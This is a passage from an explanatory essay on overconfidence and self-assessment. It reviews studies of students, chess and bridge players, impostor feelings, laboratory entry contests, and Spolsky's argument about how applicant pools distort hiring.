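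McIntosh and colleagues extended the approach of the puzzle experiment to factual knowledge in their survey of 537 British adults. Participants judged 30 statements about viruses and probability as true or false and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 ("not at all confident") to 4 ("very confident"). The correlation between knowledge and metacognitive bias was 0.26, so people who knew less tended to be less confident. Their confidence was also a poorer guide to which of their answers were right. The test did not meet the conditions for calculating sensitivity and efficiency exactly, so it cannot show whether less knowledgeable people used their information as well as others did.

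The lowest scorer got 28 per cent of the statements right, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The line McIntosh and colleagues fitted to the data predicts a bias of 2.0 for such a person, which corresponds to "a little confident". That is modest but still a little too high for someone who is guessing. The results therefore do not show whether people with less knowledge were doubtful enough.

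People can also express doubts about single answers that do not show in their overall self-ratings. In the hospital survey about Covid-19, the average self-rating was about the same at every level of knowledge. But McIntosh and colleagues note that the visitors also rated how certain they were of each answer, and the poorest performers were considerably less certain than the best. *The future of metacognition research* distinguishes these "local" judgements from "global" ones, such as a student's view of their academic ability. Local judgements probably help to form global ones, but the visitors' overall ratings did not reflect their doubts. Employers mostly ask for global judgements on application forms, so they may miss some of what applicants know about their own limits.

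A few studies have measured self-assessment when people work with an AI system. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which 246 and 452 people solved logic problems with or without a large language model. According to Koch, people in the first experiment who used the model scored about 3 points above a comparison figure but overestimated their scores by about 4. The usual tendency for weak performers to overrate themselves most was reduced or absent. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports a different result from 704 people who predicted their scores on a six-question final test. Those who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 points on average, and those in the basic AI group by 0.53. The differences between the study's five groups were not statistically significant, and the groups were about equally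 good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

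## Do skilled people underrate themselves? Top students, chess players and impostor feelings

In each of the 1999 experiments, students in the top quarter ranked themselves too low. This is the usual evidence for claim B, that highly skilled people underrate themselves. The evidence for the claim is much weaker for scores than for ranks, and the best players in a large study of tournament chess did not underrate themselves.

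### Ranks and scores at the top in 1999

The grammar test most clearly separates errors in judging one's score from errors in judging one's rank. The top quarter of test takers estimated their scores almost correctly, but they placed their performance at the 70th percentile when it was at the 89th.

Kruger and Dunning attributed top students' underestimates of their rank to the false-consensus effect, since students who found most of the questions easy may have assumed that their classmates did too. On this account, strong students overestimate their classmates, unlike weak students, who misjudge their own performance.

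The sizes of the errors give the account some support. In the three experiments that asked for both ranks and scores, the top quarter misjudged their rank by 23 per cent more than students in the next quarter down, but their score by 16 per cent less. The grading exercise also gives the account some support, because the top grammar students raised their self-rated ranks afterwards but not their estimated scores.

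The logic tests fit this explanation less well. On the first test, the top quarter also guessed their own scores too low, so they seem to have misjudged themselves too, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In their reanalysis, Ehrlinger and colleagues estimated that knowing their own score would have made top students' self-rated rank more accurate by about as much as knowing the average score. The grading exercise also has another possible explanation. Students who knew nothing about their classmates and cautiously guessed near the middle would have raised their self-ratings after seeing weaker work, even if they had never assumed that others did as well as they did.

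Strong students underrate themselves partly because the scale leaves them little room to guess too high. The highest rank they could give themselves was 99. Suppose half of the students at the 89th percentile would guess 25 points too low and the other half 25 points too high. The low guesses would be 64, but the high ones would be capped at 99. The average would be 81.5, which is 7.5 points too low even though these students have no tendency toward modesty. To bring the average down to the 70 that the grammar students gave, the guesses would have to miss by 48 points in each direction, so the cap is unlikely to be the full explanation.

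### Chess and bridge players who know their results

Tournament chess players know far more about their skill than students do. Their organisations publish an Elo rating for each player, which rises when they win and falls when they lose. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for 18.8 years on average.

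The players said that their true ability was, on average, 89 points above their rating. The standard Elo formula converts a lead of d points into the share of points a player should win, with a draw counting as half a point:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With d = 89, the share is about 0.63, so the average player claimed to be good enough to take about 63 per cent of the points from equally rated opponents, rather than the expected 50. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments* reports that about 60 per cent of players thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high.

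A year later, only 11.3 per cent of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed. If the players had been right on the whole, many more should have reached it. Some could still have been right, because a fast improver's rating lags behind their skill and a run of bad luck can lower anyone's rating for a while. Someone who rarely plays might need longer than a year, and someone who judged their ability correctly might still finish just short.

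The lowest-rated players overestimated their ability most, as claim A predicts, and the top-rated players were about right. Elo ratings have no fixed maximum, so the top players could have overestimated themselves too. Claim B therefore fails here. Kruger and Dunning's account of strong students would predict this, because chess players do not have to guess how good other people are.

Chess players can still overestimate how they will finish in a particular tournament. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in tournaments*, asked chess and poker players to forecast how they would do against the field, and both groups expected to finish higher than they did. The chess players' forecasts helped predict their results, whereas the poker players' forecasts were random guesses with an upward bias. Luck matters more in poker, and the two groups also knew different amounts about their opponents.

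People who know how their skill compares with others' can still be too optimistic about their results. In *Unskilled and optimistic*, competitive bridge players predicted their results before each session and learned afterwards how accurate they had been. They knew how good they were compared with other players and remembered their past results without bias, but their predictions were still too high, following the Dunning-Kruger pattern. If job applicants are similar, asking them how they compare with their colleagues may get more accurate answers than asking how well they would do in the role.

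### Experts, beginners and terms that do not exist

Whether experts underrate themselves depends partly on who counts as an expert. *Are experts overconfident?* (2023), a review of research from several disciplines, found only a few studies of how experts rank themselves. Most of those defined experts by their results on knowledge tests, and the experts tended to rank themselves too low. This is the best support for claim B outside the Cornell experiments. But people classed as experts by their experience, job title or degree typically overestimated how often their judgements were correct. Experts defined by knowledge had mixed results on that question. A CV mostly lists experience, titles and degrees, so an employer has little reason to assume a senior candidate is being modest.

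Experts may be less overconfident than other people but still not underconfident. Han and Dunning, in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, found this in climate science, psychological statistics and investment, where experts were at least as confident in their wrong answers as non-experts were in theirs.

In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) studied the limits of self-knowledge by asking people about invented terms. In one study, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Twelve of the terms were real, such as "home equity", and three were made up, such as "annualized credit". People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed more knowledge of the made-up terms, regardless of how much they actually knew.

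In a study that used biological terms, the researchers warned 49 participants that some of the terms were fictitious. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable still claimed to recognise more of the fictitious ones, so they were probably not just showing off. The last study, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, tested whether feeling knowledgeable causes people to make such claims. The researchers randomly assigned participants to take an easy geography quiz, a hard one or none. The easy quiz made people feel more knowledgeable about American geography, and they then claimed more familiarity than the others did with places that do not exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon.

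Some of the people who feel like experts in these studies know very little. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (2024), the same three researchers combined 17 of their studies and found that people who knew more claimed less knowledge of invented terms. The difference was greatest among people who thought of themselves as experts. The researchers call this protection against overclaiming modest. They also found that knowledgeable people decide more automatically whether they know a term, while less knowledgeable people deliberate and may talk themselves into a false sense of familiarity.

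Atir and Dunning (2025), in *Learning More Than You Can Know*, found that a first course in a subject raised students' claims to knowledge, whereas it might be expected to lower them if skill made people humble. According to INFORMS's *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do* (2025), students who took an introductory finance course claimed 56 per cent more knowledge of made-up financial terms at the end of the semester than at the start, compared with an increase of 8 per cent in a class on another subject. A course on psychology and law had a similar effect, and two years later the students' claims were still higher than before the course.

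Students choose their own courses, so the researchers also ran two experiments in which they randomly assigned people to a short lesson on GPS or on something else. The people who learned about GPS claimed more knowledge of bogus GPS terms. Atir and Dunning say this is because a little teaching makes people feel more expert and gives them enough of a framework to invent a plausible meaning for a term they have never met.

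*APS Observer's Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* describes a related idea from Carmen Sanchez and Dunning, the "beginner's bubble". Complete novices are not overconfident, but they become so after a little experience and stay that way until their skill catches up. This is the closest that research comes to the popular drawing, in which confidence peaks among near-beginners and then collapses. But overconfidence can also end because skill has risen to match it, without the person's self-rating falling.

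### What impostor questionnaires measure

Many people would cite impostor syndrome as proof that skilled people underrate themselves. Psychologists Pauline Clance and Suzanne Imes described it in 1978 after meeting successful women who believed they were frauds. It is not a recognised psychiatric disorder, and most researchers call it the impostor phenomenon.

Researchers disagree about what the impostor phenomenon consists of. In a 2025 review of 316 articles and books, reported by UVA Darden, Basima Tewfik, Jeremy Yip and Sean Martin argue that its core is a belief that other people overestimate one's abilities. They also argue that researchers have drifted towards studying fear, shame and a sense of not belonging. Someone can hold the core belief without underrating themselves. For example, a lawyer at the 80th percentile might rate themselves accurately but think the partners would place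 them at the 95th.

*Development, Factor Structure, and Psychometric Validation of the Impostor Phenomenon Assessment* instead defines the phenomenon as doubt about one's abilities and accomplishments compared with others, despite evidence to the contrary. This definition is closer to claim B, but a questionnaire about feelings can measure only the doubt, not whether the evidence contradicts it. A person who lacks skill and knows it may therefore get the same score as a capable person who doubts themselves without good reason.

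The share of people who count as impostors also depends heavily on the researcher's choices. Bravata, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence, Predictors, and Treatment of Impostor Syndrome*, reviewed 62 studies with 14,161 participants and found rates from 9 to 82 per cent. One of these studies classed 39 per cent of 654 Korean Catholics as impostors with a questionnaire cutoff score of 58, and 24 per cent with a cutoff of 62.

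Several studies have compared impostor scores with actual performance. In one that Bravata and colleagues include, 137 students filled in questionnaires before and after a mid-term exam. Those with above-median impostor scores expected to do worse than the others and felt more anxious, but their grades did not differ significantly. Another study found no link between impostor feelings and grades among 491 African American college students. Tewfik's own research on employees found that colleagues saw people with frequent impostor thoughts as no less competent than others, and perhaps better to work with. However, Bravata and colleagues also report an association between impostor feelings and impaired job performance.

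If impostor scores are unrelated to performance, people with high scores are on average as able as everyone else, but no more able. They also aren't necessarily the ones who misjudge their ability. *Impostor Phenomenon and L2 willingness to communicate* notes that impostors attribute their successes to luck, and calls this biased because their performance is unrelated to their impostor feelings. But when two groups expect different grades and receive the same ones, the pessimists may have guessed too low, the optimists too high, or both. To find out, researchers need to compare each group's predictions with its results.

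The largest synthesis so far is a meta-analysis of 301 samples with 82,438 people, *Is Impostor Phenomenon an Impostrous Construct?* (Jimenez, 2024). Jimenez concluded that impostor feelings are strongly related to several other characteristics but are not just another name for one of them. They may well be a distinct and unpleasant experience, but they are poor evidence that someone underrates their own skill.

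### Should people add 15 points to their self-rating?

In the LessWrong essay *Double-Dipping in Dunning—Kruger*, Sandy Maguire draws on the 1999 results to observe that top performers underrate their rank by about 15 percentile points. Many of them have also heard that people generally overrate themselves, so they may lower their self-rating a second time. In Maguire's example, someone at the 90th percentile first guesses 75, then subtracts 20 for overconfidence and arrives at 55. (Maguire's "double-dipping" is this second reduction, not the statistical fault of the same name.) Maguire therefore advises readers to assume they are 15 points better than they would otherwise think, unless they have evidence that they are particularly bad at something.

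The 15 points describe people whom researchers already know to be highly skilled. Maguire's readers know only how applicants rate themselves, so they need a different number, the average skill of people who give the same self-rating.

The straight line used earlier shows how different. On that line, the average self-rating is 65 and self-ratings rise by 0.2 points for each point of actual rank. Suppose that the standard deviation is 29 for actual ranks and 20 for self-ratings. The correlation between the two is then

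0.2 × 29/20 = 0.29

To predict rank from self-rating, multiply the correlation by the spread of ranks and divide by the spread of self-ratings, which gives 0.29 × 29/20, or about 0.42. For someone whose self-rating is S,

expected rank = 50 + 0.42(S − 65)

| Self-rated rank | Expected actual rank | Self-rated rank plus 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33 | 40 |
| 45 | 42 | 60 |
| 65 | 50 | 80 |
| 75 | 54 | 90 |
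| 90 | 61 | 105 |

People whose actual skill is at the 90th percentile rate themselves at 73 on average, 17 points too low, so Maguire is right about them. But people who rate themselves at 75 are at the 54th percentile on average, so they overrate themselves by 21 points. Both results follow from the same line. Highly skilled people are a minority of those who rate themselves at 75. If the errors in self-ratings follow a bell curve, about 29% of that group are in the top quarter for skill and about 19% are in the bottom quarter.

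The second reduction in Maguire's example therefore gives almost the right answer for a typical person who starts at 75. It makes the estimate less accurate for people who are really at the 90th percentile, but they cannot tell from their self-rating that they belong to this group. Adding 15 points would be correct on average only for people who rate themselves at about the 13th percentile. Subtracting a fixed amount from everyone is no better, because with these numbers people who rate themselves below about 39 should on average revise upwards, and those above that should revise downwards.

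Several replies to the essay anticipated parts of this. One commenter pointed out that sensible people with little evidence of their own skill would rate themselves close to the middle. Moving those ratings further out would make the very best and the very worst more accurate, but everyone in between less accurate. Another noticed that adding 15 points puts many people above 100 per cent. Others disputed Maguire's claim that anyone who worries about statistics and the Dunning-Kruger effect must already be well above average. An interest in statistics may go with skill at some kinds of work, but it is hardly evidence of other abilities, such as being funny.

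The formula implies that someone who claims the 90th percentile will outrank someone who claims the 45th by about 19 points on average, not 45. But the actual ranks of people with the same self-rating have a standard deviation of about 28 points, barely less than the 29 for the whole group. These figures describe everyone who could rate themselves, and job applicants may be quite different.

The formula depends on self-ratings rising with skill, and in some areas they may not. Heck, Brown and Chabris (2024) report in *A Robust Negative Relationship Between Self-Reports of Social Skills and Performance Measures* that people who rate their social skills more highly tend to do worse on tests of social intelligence. This is the relation claim C describes, although social intelligence is harder to measure than grammar or chess. Where it holds, adding points would make the highest self-ratings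 even less accurate.

### When an upward correction is justified

People have good reason to raise their self-ratings when their whole group rates itself too low, as groups do on tasks that feel very hard. If the average self-rating is 35 instead of 65 and the other numbers stay the same, someone who rates themselves at 45 should expect to be at about the 54th percentile. A milder case occurred in the creativity study by Lebuda and colleagues, where participants put themselves at 45 on average, so a person who gave that answer should have expected to be at 50.

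A person's own record can also justify a correction. Someone who predicted a poor result before each of ten exams and did better every time has reason to raise their next prediction. Feeling like an impostor is much weaker evidence, because people who feel that way do not reliably do better than others. One of Maguire's commenters suggested that people with impostor feelings should instead assume they are average for their group. If impostor feelings are unrelated to skill, that is the right starting point for someone who knows nothing else about their ability.

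Seeing other people's work can help, though in 1999 it helped only the top grammar students and not the weakest. An independent test is more dependable because it does not rely on the person's own judgement. Suppose that someone who rates themselves at 75 takes a test that has a correlation of 0.8 with skill, and comes out at the 90th percentile. If errors on the test are unrelated to errors in self-ratings, the best estimate uses both figures but gives the test much more weight:

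expected rank = 50 + 0.774 × (90 − 50) + 0.16 × (75 − 65) ≈ 83

A self-rating of 75 looked much too high before the test, when the best estimate for this person was 54, but given the test result it is about 8 points too low.

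## Laboratory contests and who chooses to enter them

Employers meet only the people who decided to apply. Economists have studied similar decisions by running laboratory contests and letting participants choose whether to compete. They can also measure the skill of the people who stayed out, which an employer can rarely do.

### A market with room for a few

The best-known of these experiments was about businesses rather than jobs. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) tested whether overconfidence could be one reason many new firms fail. Groups of 12 to 16 people played a game in which each person decided whether to enter a market without knowing the others' choices. The experimenters announced in advance how many entrants the market could support: two, four, six or eight. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and every other entrant lost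 $10. People who stayed out neither won nor lost money.

Suppose the market supports four entrants and seven people enter. The top four win $20, $15, $10 and $5, and the other three lose $10 each, so the group makes $20 in total. With nine entrants the group breaks even, and with ten or more it loses money. The group's total profit therefore measures how overcrowded the market is.

Chance decided the entrants' ranks in half of the rounds, and skill at a test decided them in the other half. Everyone took the test only after making all their entry decisions. It was a set of brain-teasers in two of the eight sessions and a quiz on sport and current events in the other six. Because the same people played both kinds of round, a general taste for risk could not explain why they entered one kind more often than the other.

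Camerer and Lovallo also varied the invitation. For four sessions, they told people when inviting them that their score on a sport and current events quiz would determine their pay, and that very good players might earn a considerable sum. People who thought they knew a lot about sport could therefore choose to join these sessions.

In the sessions with an ordinary invitation, entrants' combined profit averaged $19.79 a round when chance decided the ranks and $10.83 when skill did. In the sessions where people had volunteered knowing that skill would count, the averages were $13.96 and −$13.13. Each entrant beyond the market's capacity reduced the combined profit by $10, so ranking by skill drew in about one more person per round in the ordinary sessions and nearly three more in the volunteer sessions.

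Players forecast the number of entrants before each round, and most of their forecasts were unbiased. As Cain, Moore and Haran (2015) summarise the result in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, when skill counted, entrants expected to make money themselves but expected the other entrants to lose money.

Camerer and Lovallo called the volunteers' mistake reference group neglect. People who make it forget that the others who chose to compete also think they are skilled. If a student knows more about sport than 80 per cent of students, and only the top 40 per cent volunteer for a sports quiz, that student is average among the volunteers. A student who still expects to beat 80 per cent of the field has judged their own knowledge correctly but compared themselves with all students instead of with the other volunteers.

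The extra entry may also occur because people like taking chances on things they feel competent at, even if they do not overrate themselves. An experiment by Grieco and Hogarth supports this explanation, although they also found reference group neglect. This preference could also explain some of the difference between the two invitations, since people who volunteer for a sports quiz probably feel competent at it.

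### A replication with women and men

All but two of the original sessions had only male participants. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment in New Zealand with 59 women and 59 men. They then ran a version in the Czech Republic with 56 women and 56 men, in which ranks depended on how well participants added numbers, a task that women and men do equally well.

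The table shows how much the entrants' total profit fell when skill rather than chance decided the ranks, as a percentage of the prize money. A larger fall means more extra entrants.

| Sessions | Camerer and Lovallo | New Zealand | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invitation | 18% | 3% | 10% |
| Invitation said skill would count | 54% | 10% | 1% |

In both new experiments, average profits were lower when skill counted, but neither overall difference was statistically significant. In New Zealand, profits across all sessions were about $3 a round lower, compared with $18 in the original experiment. After leaving out two sessions whose rounds were not directly comparable, Danková and Servátka found weak evidence of the effect there (p = 0.08). In an earlier draft, they wrote that they had partially replicated the main finding, but in the final version they say they could not replicate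 it.

They also found no sign that volunteers who knew skill would count were especially keen to enter the contests. In New Zealand, women who had accepted an invitation to a sports quiz entered 27 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for women who had received the ordinary invitation. The figures for men were 48 and 45 per cent. The women's caution was reasonable, because among these volunteers the men scored better on the quiz.

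The lack of women in the original sessions does not clearly explain the different results, because men in the new experiments did not respond more strongly than women when ranks depended on skill. The studies also took place in different countries about twenty years apart, and two of the original sessions used business school students.

The new invitations may also have failed to attract an unusually skilled group. In both countries, volunteers who knew that skill would count scored no better than the other participants. Camerer and Lovallo did not report scores, so we can't tell whether their volunteers were stronger. Reference group neglect has little effect when the reference group is no more skilled than usual. The replication therefore makes the effect look less dependable, but it was not a strong test of what happens when confident people crowd into a contest.

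The statistical tests in all these experiments are also less precise than they look. Each experiment had only eight sessions, and rounds within a session are not independent because the same people play all of them.

### Easy contests and hard contests

People tend to rank themselves too high on easy tasks and too low on hard ones, so the difficulty of a contest should affect who enters it. Collins's *Overconfidence* describes a 2007 experiment in which Moore and colleagues found that too many people entered an industry when it looked easy to compete in, and too few when it looked hard.

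In their first experiment, Cain and his colleagues gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard quiz, both on mathematics and logic, and then had them choose between a contest based on their easy quiz scores and one based on their hard quiz scores. They competed in blocks of 40. In each block, one contest had a $90 prize and the other a $45 prize, and a person's chance of winning rose with their rank among those who had chosen the same contest.

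Of the 160 people, 107 chose the easy contest. The size of the prize made little difference, as 70 per cent chose the easy contest when it had the larger prize and 64 per cent when it had the smaller one. Because of the crowding, people in the easy contest could expect to win $2.52 on average, against $5.09 for those in the hard one, and 74 of the 107 would have had better prospects if they had switched.

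In the second experiment, another 160 people could also stay out of both contests and take a 10 per cent chance of $15 instead. The table shows their average scores out of ten and the scores they thought they had achieved.

| Choice | People | Easy quiz: score | Easy quiz: guess | Hard quiz: score | Hard quiz: guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard contest | 33 | 8.33 | 7.61 | 2.30 | 5.32 |
| Easy contest | 103 | 7.40 | 6.20 | 1.87 | 3.93 |
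| Stayed out | 24 | 5.58 | 3.48 | 1.21 | 3.37 |

The people who stayed out underrated themselves by about two questions on the easy quiz, but they were also the weakest of the three groups on both quizzes, so their reluctance was not a sign of hidden talent. The people who chose the hard contest had the highest scores and the highest guesses, and they overestimated their hard-quiz scores by the widest margin. Because only 24 people stayed out, the exact differences are uncertain, but the order of the groups is the reverse of what the popular belief about applicants implies.

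Cain and colleagues also conclude from these experiments that people do not neglect their competitors, but think about them and wrongly believe themselves to be better. In the first experiment, participants correctly expected the easy contest to be more crowded. In the second, half of the participants had to estimate other people's scores and choices before choosing a contest themselves. Of this half, 65 per cent chose the easy contest, compared with 64 per cent of the rest.

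The same researchers looked for this pattern among real firms. They asked 277 people at Carnegie Mellon University how well they understood what it takes to succeed in various industries, and compared the answers with records of new firms in 118 industries. More firms started in the industries people felt they understood, even after the researchers adjusted for perceived barriers to entry. This is much weaker evidence than the experiments, because the people who gave the ratings had not founded these firms and many other things affect where people start businesses.

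### Who chooses a tournament

In the market game, a person's best choice depends on who else enters. Niederle and Vesterlund removed this complication in *Do Women Shy Away from Competition?* (2007). They put 40 women and 40 men at the University of Pittsburgh into groups of two women and two men. Everyone spent five minutes adding up sets of five two-digit numbers for 50 cents per correct answer. The participants then repeated the task as a tournament, in which the best of the four earned $2 per correct answer and the others earned nothing.

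Before a third round, participants chose how they wanted to be paid. Those who chose the tournament had to beat the other three's scores from the second round, so it made no difference who else chose it. The two options paid the same on average to someone with a 25 per cent chance of winning, so strong performers should have chosen the tournament and weak ones the fixed rate.

Women and men performed equally well, but 73 per cent of the men chose the tournament, compared with 35 per cent of the women. The gap remained when Niederle and Vesterlund compared women and men with the same performance. Low-performing men entered too often to maximise their earnings, and high-performing women did not enter often enough.

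This is evidence that some able people, specifically women, hold back from competing, and equally clear evidence that some weak men compete. It does not show that the people who held back were better than those who competed.

The men were much more overconfident about their rank than the women, and people who ranked themselves higher were more likely to choose the tournament. This difference in confidence explained only part of the gap between the sexes in choosing the tournament. To explain the rest, Niederle and Vesterlund asked participants how they wanted to be paid for their first round, which was already over. A dislike of risk or of learning one's rank should affect this choice too, but a dislike of performing under competition should not. They concluded that a sizeable part of the gap came from men liking competition more.

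*Eliciting Willingness-to-Pay to Decompose Beliefs and Preferences that Determine Selection into Competition* (Chen, Dutz and colleagues, 2023) challenges this conclusion, which depends on people being as confident about a future performance as about one they have finished. Niederle and Vesterlund had warned that their method would count any difference in confidence between the two as a taste for competition. Chen and colleagues ran a new experiment in which people chose between payment schemes at many different rates, which let the researchers separate beliefs from tastes. They found that men, especially low performers, were more overconfident than women about winning in future, but found no systematic difference in how much women and men liked to compete.

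If Chen and colleagues are right, the low-performing men competed less out of a love of contests than because they overrated themselves. Job applicants also have to predict their own performance, and the extra overconfidence seems to arise from that prediction.

The size of the gap varies between studies. Danková and Servátka note that Curtis Price did not find it in 2011 with a seemingly identical design. In their own Czech experiment, which also used sums, women entered 51 per cent of the time and men 54 per cent. Their game allowed up to eight winners among 14 people, so it was less winner-takes-all.

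### Too many entrants without a general bias

Hogarth and Karelaia (2012), in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, argue that imprecise self-assessment is enough to produce many failures, and that a high failure rate therefore does not prove the entrants were overconfident. People often treat it as proof.

As an invented example, suppose that skill in a population has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that success requires a skill of at least 1. Each person's self-estimate is their true skill plus a random error, which also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Some people guess too high and others too low, but the average self-estimate equals the average skill. Everyone whose self-estimate is above 1 enters the contest.

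About 24 per cent of people in the example enter. Their average self-estimate is 1.83, but their average skill is 0.92, and more than half are below the level they need. Nobody in the example tends to overrate themselves. But some people pass the cut-off because they are skilled and others because they overestimated themselves by chance, and people who underestimated themselves are more likely to stay out.

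The entrants could avoid this by discounting their self-estimates. Skill and error vary equally in the example, so only half of the variation in self-estimates comes from skill, and the best prediction of a person's skill is half of their self-estimate:

expected skill = self-estimate / 2

Someone with a self-estimate of 1 should therefore expect a skill of 0.5, and people should enter only if their self-estimate is above 2. Those who enter have an average self-estimate of 2.64. Halving this gives an average expected skill of 1.32, which equals their average actual skill.

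| Among 1,000 people | Enter if self-estimate is above 1 | Enter if half the self-estimate is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 240 | 79 |
| Entrants with enough skill | 108 | 52 |
| Entrants with too little skill | 132 | 27 |
| People with enough skill who stay out | 51 | 107 |

Discounting removes the overconfidence, but about a third of entrants still fail, and twice as many capable people stay out. Only better information about skill can reduce both mistakes.

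Hogarth and Karelaia reach the same conclusion with a fuller model that includes the cost of entry. Their entrants already allow for error when they decide, so the term "excess entry" here means the share of entrants who fail. In one of their simulated markets, the top 31 per cent of people have enough skill to succeed, and self-estimates correlate with skill at 0.5. About 11 per cent of people enter, and 35 per cent of these fail. Of those who stay out, 26 per cent would have succeeded. If the correlation is 0.9, the share of entrants who fail drops from 35 to 7 per cent, and the share of those staying out who would have succeeded drops from 26 to 18 per cent. Even if the whole population underrates itself by 0.9 standard deviations, 20 per cent of entrants fail.

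INSEAD Knowledge traces the idea to an earlier article, published in 1984 by Harrison and March, who showed that people choosing among several options tend to be disappointed by the one they pick, even if their estimates of all the options are right on average.

Whether such entrants are "unbiased" depends on what the word means. In the example, the population's self-estimates are right on average, but a person who takes a noisy self-estimate at face value ignores something they could know. Many psychologists would call that a bias, and it affects people with high self-estimates most.

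The argument does weaken a common kind of evidence. Hogarth and Karelaia cite a survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs. Of these, 81 per cent put their own chance of success at 70 per cent or more, but only 39 per cent thought a business like theirs had odds that good. The survey left out everyone who had considered starting a business and decided against it, so its respondents were bound to be more hopeful than average. But a third of them were certain they would succeed, and selection can hardly justify certainty when so many firms fail.

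Hogarth and Karelaia also criticise Camerer and Lovallo's comparison of skill with chance. People who know something about their own skill may sensibly enter a small market that they would avoid if ranks were random, so extra entry in the skill rounds does not by itself prove overconfidence. This is a good point about the ordinary sessions, where entrants as a group still made money, but it does not explain the sessions in which volunteers lost an average of $13.13 a round. If each entrant had properly discounted their self-estimate and stayed out whenever they expected a loss, the group should not have kept losing money.

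### From entering a market to applying for a job

Applying for a job usually costs much less than entering a market. When Camerer and Lovallo's market supported four people, a successful entrant won $12.50 on average and an unsuccessful one lost $10, so entering was worthwhile only for someone with at least a 44 per cent chance of success. If a job applicant values a new job at £5,000 more than their present one, and the time spent applying at £50, a 1 per cent chance is enough to make applying worthwhile. Someone can therefore apply while correctly believing that most of the other candidates are better, so applying may not be a sign of confidence in the way that entering a costly contest is.

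An employer also screens applicants before anyone starts work, whereas nothing in the market game stops a weak player from entering and losing money. If the screening works, a weak applicant mostly just takes up some of the employer's reading time. But screening cannot find capable people who never applied. In the example with 1,000 people, discounting kept out most of the unqualified entrants but doubled the number of capable people who stayed away. That tradeoff may be good for people risking their savings on a restaurant, but it is probably bad for job applications.

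Reference group neglect could affect job applicants too. A programmer who is better than most programmers may not be better than most of the people who want a particular job. Still, the volunteers in Danková and Servátka's experiments were no more skilled than other participants, so a self-selected field is not necessarily a strong one. Applicants who don't consider who else is applying could be too hopeful or too pessimistic about their chances.

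When people decide whether to apply based on their self-ratings, those ratings also become less informative within the pool. In the example, self-estimates correlate with skill at 0.71 in the whole population but at only 0.44 among those whose self-estimate is above 1, because everyone with a lower self-estimate is missing. Even among these entrants, people with higher self-estimates are still more skilled on average. The relation can reverse within a pool only if something besides self-ratings affects who is in it.

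Hogarth and Karelaia advise venture capitalists not to equate confidence with skill, and to back a less confident entrepreneur occasionally because they may discover unexpected talent. An employer could reasonably hire some less confident applicants to learn how well confidence predicts skill. But in Hogarth and Karelaia's model, people with lower self-estimates are less skilled on average, so the model gives no reason to prefer a modest candidate when nothing else is known.

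## Spolsky's 200 résumés and how an applicant pool can invert the relation

Who applies for a job depends on more than people's opinions of themselves. Skilled people may not apply because they already have good jobs, and weak candidates may turn up in many applicant pools because nobody hires them. Joel Spolsky, co-founder of the software company Fog Creek, made the best-known version of this argument in January 2005 on his blog, Joel on Software.

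### The best of 200 applicants

Spolsky noticed that almost every software company claimed to hire only the top 1 per cent of programmers. A company that receives 200 résumés and hires one person may think it has hired from the top 0.5 per cent. Spolsky argued that this does not follow, even if programmers can be ranked from best to worst and the company always finds the best of its 200 applicants, because the other 199 then apply somewhere else.

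Spolsky gave the extreme example of a world of 1,000,000 programmers in which the worst 199 apply for every job and never get one, while each of the other 999,801 gets a job as soon as they apply. Every vacancy then attracts the same 199 people and one other, whom the employer hires. Each employer believes it is hiring the top 0.5 per cent, but the new employee could be anyone in the top 99.9801 per cent.

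Spolsky admitted he was exaggerating a lot. His point was that a pile of résumés represents applications rather than people, so people who apply often are over-represented. He also thought the good developers he knew "barely ever apply for jobs at all", and that many had taken a summer internship and stayed.

In a follow-up, *Finding Great Developers* (Joel on Software, 2006), Spolsky guessed that a great developer applies for about four jobs in a career, while seriously unqualified people apply for 300 or 1,000 at once. He thought that of 1,000 résumés on a manager's desk in Palo Alto, 970 come from the same incompetent people who apply for every job in town, and only 30 are worth considering, with perhaps one of those from a great programmer.

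These figures require incompetent programmers to apply for jobs far more often than competent ones. Suppose that one programmer in ten is incompetent. To send 970 of every 1,000 résumés, the incompetent programmers must apply 970/30 × 9 = 291 times as often as the others.

Few job seekers seem to apply on that scale. Faberman and Kudlyak (2016), in *The Intensity of Job Search and Search Duration*, studied 17.26 million applications from 4.77 million people on an American website that mostly advertises hourly jobs. Each person sent an average of 3.6 applications, and 40 per cent applied for only one job there. Davis and Samaniego de la Parra (2024), in *Application Flows*, found that some postings on a technical job board received far more applications than others, which would be surprising if the same people applied for every job.

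The first of these studies also gives Spolsky some support. People who searched for longer sent more applications per week throughout their search, and they tended to have poor prospects, such as older men who had lost a long-held job. They are therefore over-represented among applicants, because they apply both more often and for more weeks. But Faberman and Kudlyak had no measure of skill, and someone can have poor prospects without having poor ability.

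The quality of an applicant pool also depends on where the employer recruits. Fog Creek wrote personally to computer science students about its summer internships and received about 200 applications for each place, the same number as in Spolsky's 2005 example. Spolsky was delighted with many of the people he found this way. When he accidentally advertised the internships on a general student job site, hundreds of people applied and none got past the first round.

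### Slush piles and people who cannot take a hint

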